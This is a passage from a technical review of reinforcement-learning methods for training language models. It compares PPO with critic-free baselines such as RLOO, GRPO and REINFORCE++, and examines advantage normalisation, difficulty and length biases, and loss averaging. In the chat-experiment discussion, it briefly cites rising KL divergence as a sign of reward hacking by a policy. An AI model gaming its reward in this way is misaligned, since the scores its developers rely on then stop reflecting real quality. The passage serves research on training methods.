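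To test whether the cross-entropy loss used for SPPO's critic explained the gain, SPPO's developers added it to token-level PPO. Performance still collapsed, and they stopped that run and the ordinary PPO run after 500 steps. But the TPPO team found that the same change improved PPO, and in Open-Reasoner-Zero, Hu and colleagues trained token-level PPO stably on models of up to 32 billion parameters, so predicting a value at every token does not always cause collapse. Batch size may have contributed, since SPPO's 1.5-billion-parameter runs used batches of 256, compared with 8,192 responses in Open-Reasoner-Zero.

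The SPPO paper also compares the methods on five simulated control tasks where the only reward is a 0 or 1 at the end. SPPO matched or beat PPO on all five. On two tasks with up to 1,000 steps, PPO's success rate stayed low while SPPO learned. The paper attributes this to PPO failing to pass the final reward back to earlier steps. That explanation would not fit PPO at $\lambda = 1$, where every step gets the full return. Noise from the critic is a plausible alternative, since each update on those two tasks used only eight attempts.

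A smaller critic does seem to be enough for predicting from the prompt. With a 1.5-billion-parameter critic, the 7-billion-parameter policy reached 58.6%, slightly above the 58.1% it reached with a full-sized critic, and memory use fell by 12.8%. The predictions were still rough. On 200 held-out prompts, they had a correlation of 0.64 with the policy's success rate over 64 attempts. The critic predicted about 0.5 for problems that the policy almost never solved and 0.8 for those it almost always solved.

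These errors add noise but not bias. On a problem the policy never solves, every response gets an advantage of about −0.5, and the resulting updates cancel only on average. A baseline closer to zero would avoid most of that noise.

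## Replacing the value model with averages over sampled responses

SPPO trains a whole language model to estimate one number per prompt, the policy's chance of success. Averaging the rewards of several responses to the prompt estimates the same number without a value model. Removing the value model is the largest ablation of PPO, because it also removes the value loss, the value model's initialisation and pretraining, GAE and the choice of $\lambda$. Every token in a response then gets the same share of the final reward.

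### Four baselines without a critic

The methods below differ in the number they subtract from the reward. $R_i$ is the reward of the $i$-th of $K$ responses to a prompt, and $N$ is the number of responses in the whole batch.

| Method | Baseline for response $i$ | Responses generated per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) | Mean of the other responses, $\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j$ | 2 or more |
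| GRPO | Group mean, $\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j}R_j$ | 2 or more |
| ReMax | $R(\hat y)$, where the policy writes $\hat y$ by always choosing the most likely next token | 1, plus $\hat y$ |
| REINFORCE++ | Batch mean, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}R_n$ | 1 or more |

The simplest policy-gradient method is usually called REINFORCE. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from Open-Reasoner-Zero, compares all four formulas. GRPO also divides the result by the group's standard deviation, and REINFORCE++ divides it by the batch's.

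Suppose four responses to one prompt get preference rewards of 3, 1, 0 and 0. The response $\hat y$ gets 2, and the batch average is 0.5. Before any division, the advantages are:

| Reward | RLOO | GRPO | ReMax | REINFORCE++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.67 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | −1.33 | −1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 0 | −1.33 | −1 | −2 | −0.5 |

Each RLOO value is 4/3 of the GRPO value beside it. Lambert gives the general identity, in which $\bar R$ is the group mean:

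$$R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j \;=\; \frac{K}{K-1}\,\big(R_i - \bar R\big)$$

GRPO's baseline includes the response's own reward. A baseline that depends on the response normally biases the update, but the identity shows that here it only multiplies every advantage by $(K-1)/K$. If all groups have the same size, advantage whitening removes this factor, and Adam removes most of it.

The baselines also leave different amounts of noise in the advantages. For a prompt that the policy solves with probability $p$, an RLOO advantage has a variance of $p(1-p)\frac{K}{K-1}$. In the earlier example with success rates of 90% and 10%, this variance is 0.18 with two responses, 0.12 with four and 0.10 with eight. It is 0.09 if the baselines are the exact success rates and 0.25 if the baseline is the batch mean.

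ReMax uses the reward of a single response, $\hat y$, as its baseline. On a problem that the policy solves 90% of the time, the average squared advantage is 0.10 if $\hat y$ is correct, close to the 0.09 obtained by using the exact success rate as the baseline. If $\hat y$ is wrong, the average rises to 0.90.

When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from those responses. With a 90% success rate, this happens in about 66% of groups of four and 43% of groups of eight. DAPO therefore discards such groups and samples other prompts.

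### The argument of *Back to Basics*

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) made an early case for dropping the critic in preference training. In PPO, bootstrapping reduces noise but adds some bias. That tradeoff makes sense for a robot controller that starts from random weights, because a few noisy updates can ruin training. A fine-tuned language model starts with most of its probability on a few plausible next tokens, so Ahmadian and colleagues expected its gradients to vary much less. If so, bootstrapping adds bias for a reduction in noise that training does not need.

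They also argued that valuing unfinished text is unnecessary. The reward model scores only the complete response, and each token determines the next state with certainty, so one can treat the whole response as a single action. They expected clipping to matter little because the policy changes slowly.

The first experiment varied $\lambda$ in PPO on Llama-7B with dialogue data. The training reward was highest at $\lambda = 1$ and fell steadily as $\lambda$ was lowered to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. This directly tests $\lambda$ with preference rewards, but it measures the reward, not the quality of the responses. A low $\lambda$ can also act like a stronger KL penalty, which would lower the reward. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it slightly improved the reward.

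For the main comparison, they trained Pythia-6.9B to summarise Reddit posts, and both Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues. GPT-4 compared the models' responses with reference responses from the datasets. The table gives the win rates and, in the last column, the average response length for Llama.

| Method | Critic | Summaries, Pythia (%) | Dialogue, Pythia (%) | Dialogue, Llama (%) | Length, Llama (tokens) |
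|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 | 16.5 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | Yes | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 | 39.1 |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | No | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 | 47.2 |
| RLOO, 2 responses | No | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 | 58.6 |
| RLOO, 4 responses | No | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 | 60.6 |

RLOO beat PPO in every comparison, but the critic accounts for little of the difference. Vanilla policy gradient keeps the critic, sets $\lambda$ to 1 and drops both the clipping and the probability ratio. Those changes added 2.8, 7.2 and 20.3 points over PPO. Replacing the critic with a moving average of past rewards then added only 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0. These smaller gains may be noise, since RLOO did 3.9 points better on Pythia dialogue with two responses than with four, and theory predicts the opposite.

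RLOO's further gains may come partly from training on more responses to each prompt. Response length is another possible cause, because the win rate on Llama rises with length across all five rows, and GPT-4 may have preferred longer replies regardless of quality. PPO's responses averaged only 16.5 tokens, which suggests that something went wrong in that run. A critic that undervalues unfinished text would shorten responses, as in Yuan and colleagues' mathematics runs, but Ahmadian and colleagues do not trace the cause.

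### How the argument has held up

Later accuracy tests on mathematics fit the claim that token-level critics add little, at least for critics trained in the usual way. VinePPO's gains, however, suggest that accurate step values would help.

The claim about low variance is harder to extend beyond short replies. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper bound on the variance of the simplest gradient estimate, in which the reward multiplies the sum of all the tokens' log-probability gradients. If the reward is between 0 and 1, the variance is at most $CH$, where $H$ is the number of tokens and $C$ limits the squared gradient of any one token. The bound is therefore 100 times as large for a 6,000-token chain of thought as for a 60-token reply. Actual variance may grow more slowly, but a strong starting policy does not by itself keep it low.

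More recent experiments suggest that training on human preferences may not even require several responses per prompt. Hu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 20,000 prompts, using a reward model trained on about 700,000 human comparisons. On a chat benchmark, REINFORCE++ scored 46.7 with one response per prompt, while GRPO scored 46.8 and RLOO 44.6 with four each. ReMax scored 45.1. They did not include PPO in this comparison, so the results do not show whether removing the value model helped.

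### Comparisons at equal numbers of responses

A fair comparison uses the same number of responses in each update, because a method without a value model could otherwise do better just by training on more data. Sampling more responses per prompt then means using fewer prompts. Choi and colleagues tested this trade-off on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, using the same precomputed baseline for each prompt in both conditions. Gradients were noisier with eight responses to each prompt than with one response to each of eight times as many prompts, and the difference was larger on a mixture of subjects than on mathematics alone.

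They then trained two policies on six kinds of problems with verifiable rewards. PPO, with $\lambda = 1$, used one response per prompt, RLOO used two and DAPO used eight. All three methods used the same number of responses per update. The last row of the table comes from Hu and colleagues, who trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve competition mathematics by running Python code.

| Policy and task | PPO (%) | Critic-free methods (%) |
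|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, six domains | 57.2 | RLOO 56.4, DAPO 56.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B, six domains | 49.3 | RLOO 48.3, DAPO 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics with Python | 21.9 | GRPO 22.6, REINFORCE++ with group baseline 24.1 |

PPO leads by 0.5 to 1.4 points in the first two rows and trails GRPO by 0.7 in the third. The scores appear to come from single runs, so some of these gaps may be due to the random seed. The version of REINFORCE++ in the last row subtracts the group mean before whitening across the batch. About half of its 2.2-point lead over PPO comes from the 2025 AIME, which has only 30 problems. This version also uses a different KL loss from GRPO. None of these results shows a large general advantage for either approach.

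### Batch size and the length of the task

Wei and colleagues think such comparisons disagree because each covers only one batch size. They did more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, and gave PPO and GRPO the same policy loss and the same number of responses per update.

Their explanation starts from the direction of the gradient, since modern optimisers mostly ignore its size. An estimator has an alignment $c$, the cosine of the angle between its average gradient and the true one, and a noise scale $\nu$. With $B$ responses, the expected cosine is about

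$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

A larger batch reduces the noise term but cannot raise the cosine above $c$. PPO with $\lambda < 1$ should have less noise than GRPO but a lower $c$, because errors in the critic's predictions bias its advantages. Suppose PPO has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$, and GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 400$. With 64 responses, PPO's expected cosine is 0.50 and GRPO's is 0.37. With 4,096 responses, PPO's is 0.79 and GRPO's is 0.95. The two are equal at about 430 responses.

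In the experiments, PPO used VAPO's length-adaptive rule with three values of $\alpha$. A larger $\alpha$ makes PPO rely less on the critic. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the first token of a long response gets almost none of the final reward directly. It gets about 14% with $\alpha$ at 0.5 and about 51% with $\alpha$ at 1.5.

The mathematics runs trained Qwen2.5-3B on responses of up to 4,096 tokens, with three seeds and a reward for correct answers. The terminal runs trained Qwen3.5-4B to complete tasks by typing commands, with up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens. Wei and colleagues considered two methods tied if their scores differed by no more than two standard errors.

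| Task | PPO with $\alpha = 0.1$ | PPO with $\alpha = 0.5$ | PPO with $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 to 4,096 responses per update | GRPO leads from 1,024 | Level from 1,024 | Level from 256 |
| Terminal tasks, 128 to 2,048 responses per update | Not tested | Level at 2,048 | Level at 2,048 |

PPO therefore did better on small batches, and GRPO overtook it on mathematics only when PPO relied heavily on its critic. GRPO needed a larger batch to catch up on the terminal tasks. The same pattern appeared in a simulated pendulum task with $\alpha = 0.5$. GRPO did better than PPO at every batch size when episodes had 5 actions, and at 1,024 or more episodes per update when episodes had 25 actions. With 200 actions, it matched PPO only at 65,536 episodes per update.

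Two features of the design favour PPO. The mathematics critic sees the reference answer and a worked solution, which an ordinary critic does not. Liang and colleagues found that similar extra information made critics considerably better. PPO also sampled one response per prompt while GRPO sampled up to 16, so with 256 responses PPO trained on 256 problems and GRPO on as few as 16. The greater variety of problems is a benefit of having a critic, but REINFORCE++ offers it too, and Wei and colleagues compared PPO only with GRPO. The terminal runs used a single training seed, so their error bars do not include the variation between runs.

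### What removing the critic saves

Models in training take up most of the memory. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that a model in training needs 18 bytes per parameter, including gradients and optimiser state, while a frozen model needs 2. By this estimate, with 7-billion-parameter models, PPO needs about 280 gigabytes and GRPO about 140, excluding memory for intermediate results.

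That comparison slightly exaggerates the saving, because the PPO total includes a reward model and the GRPO total does not. The critic alone takes 126 gigabytes. Removing it saves 45% of the memory in preference training, and 50% in mathematics training that uses neither a reward model nor a reference model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, likewise puts the saving at close to half.

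The saving in time is smaller, because generation takes as long as before. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) identifies token-by-token generation as the main bottleneck for both PPO and GRPO. According to *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a critic the same size as the policy accounts for half of the work other than generation, with 2 of the 16 units spent on predictions and 6 on updates.

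The same paper measured the savings from not training the critic. On eight A100 GPUs, the time per step fell from 582 to 421 seconds, and peak memory per GPU fell from 32.4 to 23.0 gigabytes. A 300-step run took 281 GPU-hours instead of 388. The faster run appears to have kept a frozen critic, so removing the critic entirely should save somewhat more.

On those timings, a method that does not train a critic could process about 38% more responses in the same time, if time grows in proportion to the number of responses. Whether dropping the critic helps depends on how many more responses the method then needs. Wei and colleagues estimate that the critic is worth training when the compute budget is small. Once batches are large enough for GRPO to match PPO's performance, GRPO does so with less compute.

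### What it loses in credit assignment

A group baseline cannot distinguish a mistake from the good steps around it. An ordinary value model can barely do so either, so removing it does less harm than removing a perfectly accurate one would.

The matched comparisons do not isolate the effect of losing per-token values. When Choi and colleagues found PPO about a point ahead of RLOO, PPO had both a value for every token and twice as many prompts per update. An experiment could isolate credit assignment by keeping PPO's critic, batch and $\lambda = 1$, but using the critic's prediction at the prompt in place of its prediction at each token. SPPO comes close to this, but it also trains the critic differently.

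Preference training must also assign credit for the KL penalty. Lambert explains that RLOO adds up the penalty over the whole response and subtracts the total from the score. If the 100th token of a 300-token response incurs a penalty of 0.5, the advantage of all 300 tokens falls by 0.5, including the 200 later tokens that could not have caused the penalty.

Avoiding this loss doesn't require a critic. For each token's advantage, REINFORCE++ subtracts only the penalties from that token onwards, so in the example it lowers the advantage of the first 100 tokens and leaves the rest unchanged. PPO's return at $\lambda = 1$ does the same. GRPO usually adds a separate KL term for each token to the training loss.

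### One response per prompt and long tool use

Group averages suit mathematics because generating another attempt at a problem takes little compute. A software agent may need hours of computer time for each attempt. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model on terminal tasks. Some attempts made more than 300 tool calls, and a single batch took hundreds of hours in isolated test environments. They sampled one attempt per task, so there was no group to average, and used PPO with a pretrained critic.

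PPO raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 49.4% to 64.0%. The reward was based on how many of a task's automatic checks the attempt passed. An earlier training run with a pass-or-fail reward never beat the starting model, so the critic alone doesn't explain the gain. The result shows that PPO can work at this scale with one attempt per task, but it doesn't show that replacing the critic with a batch mean would have failed.

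Tool use alone does not determine whether a value model works better than averages over sampled responses. In Hu and colleagues' mathematics runs with Python, both critic-free methods did at least as well as PPO. Those problems are easy to attempt repeatedly from the same starting point.

Longer agent sessions can make it hard to define a group of comparable responses. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the software around a coding agent may shorten its history, rewrite the request or hand part of the work to another agent. One session then yields several training samples with different prompts and the same final outcome. PPO can assign a value to each sample separately, whereas a group mean needs several responses to the same prompt. The report's other reason for using PPO is that a bad tool call can be penalised without penalising the whole session. The report explains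 the choice of PPO but is not a controlled comparison with GRPO.

Some methods avoid both a separate critic and large groups of responses. POISE needs only two responses per prompt. *SAPO* (2026) proposes a single model that acts as both policy and critic and learns from one response per prompt. This saves the memory a second model would use, but makes the two tasks share weights.

A separate critic can also use information that the policy must not see. The KAT-Coder developers say they give their critic final rewards and test outcomes, among other information. This is risky if the outcome belongs to the response that PPO is scoring, because the baseline can then cancel the learning signal, as in POISE's same-response test. According to Wei and colleagues, this cannot happen if the extra information is independent of the next token, given the text so far. A reference solution meets this condition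 because it exists before the policy writes anything.

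## Normalising advantages and weighting tokens

Training code usually whitens the advantages and then averages the loss over tokens before updating the policy's weights, whether the advantages come from a critic or a group average. These two steps determine how much each prompt, response and token counts in the update.

### Whitening over a minibatch, a batch or a group

Methods differ in which set of advantages supplies the mean and standard deviation for whitening.

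| Level | Source of the mean and standard deviation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minibatch | The data in one gradient step | PPO in Andrychowicz and colleagues' robot study |
| Whole batch | All the responses from one iteration | REINFORCE++ |
| Group | The responses to one prompt | GRPO |

Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch scales every advantage by the same factor, so it keeps the size of updates steadier without changing the relative weights of prompts. Minibatch whitening does the same with more noise, so a response's advantage depends slightly on which others share its minibatch. If half the responses are correct, the average of 32 rewards of 0 or 1 has a standard error of 0.09, compared with 0.016 for 1,024 rewards. The small size of these effects is consistent with Andrychowicz and colleagues' finding that minibatch whitening made little difference.

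Subtracting the mean can flip an advantage's sign. Suppose a critic's predictions are mostly too low, so the advantages in a batch average 0.3. A correct response to an easy problem, for which the critic predicted 0.9, has an advantage of 0.1. Whitening makes this advantage negative, so PPO lowers the probability of a correct response. These flips add noise but little bias, because subtracting a constant from every advantage acts as a baseline. Reward whitening doesn't act as a baseline, because it adds a constant to every token's reward.

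Subtracting the group mean can also flip the signs of advantages when the reward model scores one response very inaccurately. Suppose four responses deserve scores of 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, but the reward model gives the last one 3.0. The group mean rises from 0.5 to 1.2, so the two best responses now have negative advantages, even though the reward model scored both correctly.

Ono and colleagues point out this problem. In their Reddit summarisation runs, they measured how often advantages had the wrong sign, using a reward model in place of human judges to determine the correct sign. With a 1-billion-parameter policy, groups of 8 responses, and advantages that subtracted the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, the share with the wrong sign grew during training. The policy's win rate against human-written summaries peaked at 55.8% and ended at 21.0%. It ended at 26.2%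 with groups of 4 and 23.2% with groups of 16. A larger group gives a steadier mean, but that does not help much if the reward model used in training repeatedly makes the same kind of mistake.

### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

Division by the group's standard deviation gives each prompt its own divisor. With eight responses and rewards of 0 or 1, the advantages are:

| Correct responses | Standard deviation | Correct, before division | Correct, after | Wrong, before division | Wrong, after |
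|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.33 | 0.875 | 2.65 | −0.125 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 1.73 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.33 | 0.125 | 0.38 | −0.875 | −2.65 |

Before division by the standard deviation, the absolute values of the eight advantages add up to 1.75 for a hard prompt with one correct response and 4 for a middling prompt with four. After division, they add up to 5.3 and 8. Division therefore raises the hard prompt's weight from 44% to 66% of the middling prompt's. A very easy prompt, with seven correct responses, gains just as much.

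In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this a difficulty bias. They propose Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. They object less to whitening across a batch, because it treats all prompts alike.

*Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) derives what training maximises without the division. If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, the average gradient from a group of $G$ responses is

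$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g] = \frac{G-1}{G}\,\nabla p.$$

The factor is the same for every prompt, so training maximises the average success rate. The same reasoning gives the gradient with division, where $m$ is the number of correct responses in the group:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sqrt{m(G-m)}\,\big]}{G\,p(1-p)}\,\nabla p$$

The factor in front of $\nabla p$ now depends on the prompt's difficulty:

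| Success rate $p$ | Without division, $G=8$ | With division, $G=8$ | With division, very large $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.875 | 1.86 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 0.875 | 2.33 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.875 | 2.61 | 10.1 |

With groups of eight responses, dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards gives an improvement on even the hardest prompts at most 43% more weight than the same improvement on a prompt with a 50% success rate. The effect is limited because most groups for a very hard prompt contain no correct response and so contribute nothing. With very large groups, an improvement on a prompt with a 1% success rate counts five times as much as the same improvement at 50%. Difficulty bias is therefore a greater concern with groups of 64 than with groups of 8.

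The factor is always positive, so with rewards of 0 or 1 the division changes how much a prompt counts but not the direction of its average gradient.

Extra weight on hard prompts is a bias only if the goal is the highest average success rate. Some developers care more about solving a problem at least once in many attempts, and may want to emphasise hard prompts. *Prompts Live on an Arc* pursues the second goal by choosing how often to sample prompts of each difficulty. When the training loss omits the division, its method compensates by adjusting the sampling rates and keeps most of its gain.

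### The bias proof in REINFORCE++

Hu and colleagues, who developed REINFORCE++, object to group normalisation on statistical grounds. They write each reward as $r_i = \theta + \varepsilon_i$, where $\theta$ is the prompt's true average reward and $\varepsilon_i$ is the response's true advantage. They assume the true advantages are independent and normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$. In a group of $N$ responses, GRPO's estimate is $(\varepsilon_i - \bar\varepsilon)/D$, where $D$ is the group's standard deviation. For a given $\varepsilon_i$, the average of $D^2$ is

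$$\mathbb{E}[D^2 \mid \varepsilon_i] = \frac{(N-1)^2}{N^2}\,\sigma^2 + \frac{N-1}{N^2}\,\varepsilon_i^2.$$

A response with an unusually high or low reward increases the number its own advantage is divided by. Hu and colleagues conclude that the average estimate differs from $\varepsilon_i$ for any finite group size.

Strictly, dividing by any fixed number other than 1 also fails this test, even if that number is the standard deviation of an infinitely large batch. This is harmless because it rescales all advantages equally. The problem specific to groups is that the divisor depends on the response. In a group of eight, normalisation multiplies the advantage of a response two standard deviations above the prompt's average by a factor about a quarter smaller than the one for a response close to the average. In a batch of 1,024, the difference is negligible.

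This bias is mild, and the average advantage keeps the right sign. The bias acts like a soft limit on extreme scores, which could help with preference rewards because reward models are often least reliable for extreme scores. For rewards of 0 or 1, which are not normally distributed, the bias takes the form of the prompt weights in the table above.

No whitened advantage in a group of $N$ can exceed $\sqrt{N-1}$, which is 2.65 for eight responses, although Hu and colleagues also warn that advantages explode when a group's rewards are nearly equal and the standard deviation approaches zero. Whitening can, however, give trivial differences as much weight as important ones. Preference scores of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03 give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8. If the reward model's scores are only accurate to within 0.1, training on the first group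 fits the policy to noise. This cannot happen with rewards of 0 or 1, because a mixed group of eight has a standard deviation of at least 0.33.

### Tests of batch and group normalisation

Hu and colleagues compared GRPO with REINFORCE++ on mathematics and logic problems with verifiable rewards.

| Training data | Test | GRPO (%) | REINFORCE++ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 AIME 2024 problems | The same problems | 95.0 | 71.0 |
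| 30 AIME 2024 problems | AIME 2025, one attempt | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Logic puzzles | Puzzles of varying difficulty | 55.7 | 62.1 |
| MATH problems | AIME 2024 | 19.0 | 21.0 |
| MATH problems | AMC 2023 | 59.2 | 60.5 |
| MATH problems | MATH-500 | 73.0 | 72.0 |

They interpret the first two rows as catastrophic overfitting by GRPO. Given 16 attempts at each AIME 2025 problem, REINFORCE++ solved 40.0% and GRPO 0.4%. Solving one of the 30 problems would give 3.3%, so the 0.4% is either an estimate from more attempts or a misprint. Training on only 30 problems is also very unusual. With the MATH training data, the two methods differ by at most about two points.

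These runs do not isolate the effect of the standard deviation, because REINFORCE++ also subtracted the batch mean where GRPO subtracted the group mean. In the mathematics runs with Python, REINFORCE++ led GRPO by 1.5 points. Those runs were a closer comparison because both methods subtracted the group mean, although their KL losses differed.

In the chat experiment with preference rewards, GRPO and REINFORCE++ ended with nearly identical scores on the chat benchmark, so there is little reason to prefer either based on this experiment. Their responses averaged 860 and 832 tokens, respectively. GRPO's reward rose faster, but so did its KL divergence, which Hu and colleagues regard as a sign of reward hacking.

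According to Hu and colleagues, the larger ScaleRL study also found batch normalisation slightly better than group normalisation in both final performance and compute efficiency. They cite DLER, a study of length control, which found that when the program cut off long responses, accuracy fell with group normalisation but held steady with batch normalisation.

### "Tricks or Traps?"

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, tested normalisation and several other techniques separately within one program. They are not the team behind Dr. GRPO. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, starting from both the base versions and the "aligned" versions, which had been trained further after pretraining. Each batch contained eight responses, of up to about 8,000 tokens each, to each of 128 mathematics problems. They used PPO's clipped loss without a critic or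 KL penalty.

The team prepared three training sets of 5,000 problems. The easy set came from grade-school mathematics and the simplest MATH problems, and the medium and hard sets came from a collection of harder problems. They measured accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

Removing the standard deviation made training more stable and accurate on easy problems but made little difference on hard ones. The team explains that the policy soon solved nearly all the easy problems, so the standard deviation became very small and dividing by it greatly enlarged the advantages.

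The experiment removed division by the batch standard deviation, which can be much smaller than a group's. If 99% of responses are correct, the batch standard deviation is about 0.1, so dividing by it makes every advantage ten times as large. A group of eight with both correct and incorrect responses has a standard deviation of at least 0.33, so dividing by it makes advantages at most three times as large. The result is evidence against dividing by a small batch standard deviation, but weaker evidence about the difficulty bias in GRPO. The paper's text describes subtracting a batch mean, but its formula uses a group mean, so it is unclear exactly what was compared.

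The team next subtracted the group mean and compared the two divisors. Dividing by the batch standard deviation worked better than dividing by the group's on both model sizes. They attribute this to smaller gradients, but this explanation can hold only while many responses are wrong. Once more than 87.5% of the batch is correct, its standard deviation falls below 0.33, and every mixed group gets larger advantages than dividing by its own standard deviation would give. A more general explanation is that a shared divisor preserves the relative weights of prompts.

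The team also reports that group normalisation worked at every reward scale, while batch normalisation did better with larger rewards. This is surprising, since both methods cancel the reward's scale when there is no KL penalty. The difference may come from chance or from some other part of the reward. The published settings list a single random seed, and the paper shows most results as smoothed curves without exact scores, so small differences between the curves are weak evidence.

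REINFORCE++ depends on the reward's scale when it includes a KL penalty. Hu and colleagues recommend rewards of 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. This doubles the reward gap between right and wrong answers, which halves the relative strength of the penalty.

*Tricks or Traps?* introduces Lite PPO, which normalises advantages with the group mean and batch standard deviation and averages the loss over tokens. Lite PPO beat GRPO and DAPO on both base models, and those two methods often collapsed after peaking. DAPO also uses wider clipping, a penalty for overlong responses and a filter that drops uniform groups, so Lite PPO's lead over it may not come from the choice of standard deviation.

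### How division can cancel a length penalty

Group division causes a more serious problem when the reward contains a small extra term. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, wanted reasoning models to solve problems with fewer tokens. A wrong answer earned 0, and a correct answer earned

$$R = 1 - \alpha f(\text{length}),$$

where $f$ rises from 0 to 1 as the response gets longer than the average correct response to the same prompt. The setting $\alpha$ is meant to control how strongly training favours short answers.

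Suppose all the responses to a prompt are correct and their rewards are spread evenly between $1-\alpha$ and 1. The mean is $1-\alpha/2$ and the standard deviation is $\alpha/\sqrt{12}$, so the shortest response gets a normalised advantage of

$$\frac{1-(1-\alpha/2)}{\alpha/\sqrt{12}} = \sqrt 3 \approx 1.73.$$

The $\alpha$ cancels. A penalty of 0.001 pushes the policy towards short answers as hard as a penalty of 0.4.

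The cancellation happens only when every response is correct. If $\alpha = 0.1$ and four of eight responses are wrong, the standard deviation is about 0.48, and the shortest and longest correct responses differ in advantage by about 0.2. When all are correct, the difference is about 3.5, so the penalty is about 16 times stronger on problems the policy always solves.

Arora and Zanette tested the division on a reasoning model. Response length fell rapidly, and then accuracy dropped sharply. Their main experiments used RLOO advantages without division, and $\alpha$ worked as intended in those runs. With $\alpha = 0.1$, their 7-billion-parameter model's responses to MATH problems shortened from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and accuracy fell by 1%. With $\alpha = 0.2$, its responses to AIME problems shortened from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and accuracy fell by 2%.

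The same problem can affect any small term in a reward, such as a bonus for correct formatting. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation usually avoids it, because prompts with wrong answers keep the divisor large. But if the policy solves nearly every problem in the batch, that divisor also shrinks to about the size of the small term.

### Averaging the loss per response or per token

After computing the loss at each token, the program has to combine the losses into one number. It can average within each response first and then across the $G$ responses, or average over all tokens at once:

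$$L_{\text{response}} = \frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\ell_{i,t} \qquad\qquad L_{\text{token}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i |y_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\ell_{i,t}$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, and $\ell_{i,t}$ is the loss at token $t$. GRPO averages the loss within each response and then across responses, while DAPO averages it over all tokens. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) also describes Dr. GRPO's method, which gives every token a fixed weight regardless of response length.

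For one response of 1,000 tokens and another of 4,000, the weights are:

| Method | Each token of the short response | Each token of the long response | Long response's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average per response | 0.0005 | 0.000125 | 50% |
| Average per token | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 80% |

If every token in a response has the same advantage $\hat A(y)$, averaging per response gives a gradient proportional to

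$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\hat A(y)}{|y|}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right],$$

where $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability of the whole response. The policy is therefore maximising its advantage per token. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.5 costs 0.0005 per token at 1,000 tokens, but only 0.000125 at 4,000. The policy can reduce its penalty by making wrong answers longer. For correct answers the incentive is reversed, and shorter ones gain more.

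Liu, Chen and colleagues identified this length bias in GRPO and argued that it could explain part of the growth in response length during reasoning training. Many developers had read longer responses as a sign that the policy was learning to check its own work. In their Dr. GRPO experiments on mathematics, removing both the length and standard-deviation terms stopped wrong responses from growing steadily longer, without lowering accuracy. The length term is the more likely cause of that growth, because the standard deviation does not depend on response length when the reward is 0 or 1.

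The bias also affects PPO. PPO's objective sums the loss over tokens, but every popular open-source implementation that Liu, Chen and colleagues examined divided this sum by response length, even before GRPO appeared. The researchers suspect that the practice comes from pretraining, where every training sequence has the same length and the division is harmless.

Averaging per response also changes the effect of whitening. Suppose correct responses have 1,000 tokens and an advantage of 0.5, and an equal number of wrong responses have 3,000 tokens and an advantage of −0.5. The mean over tokens is −0.25, and subtracting it gives advantages of 0.75 and −0.25. This shift is a harmless baseline when all tokens have equal weight, but with per-response averaging it adds $0.25/|y|$ to each token's weighted advantage, which favours short responses whether they are right or wrong.

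### What ablations of token averaging found

*Tricks or Traps?* compared per-token and per-response averaging on the base and aligned versions of Qwen3-8B. The base model learned faster and reached higher peak accuracy with per-token averaging, especially on hard problems. The aligned model did better with per-response averaging on most of the training sets.

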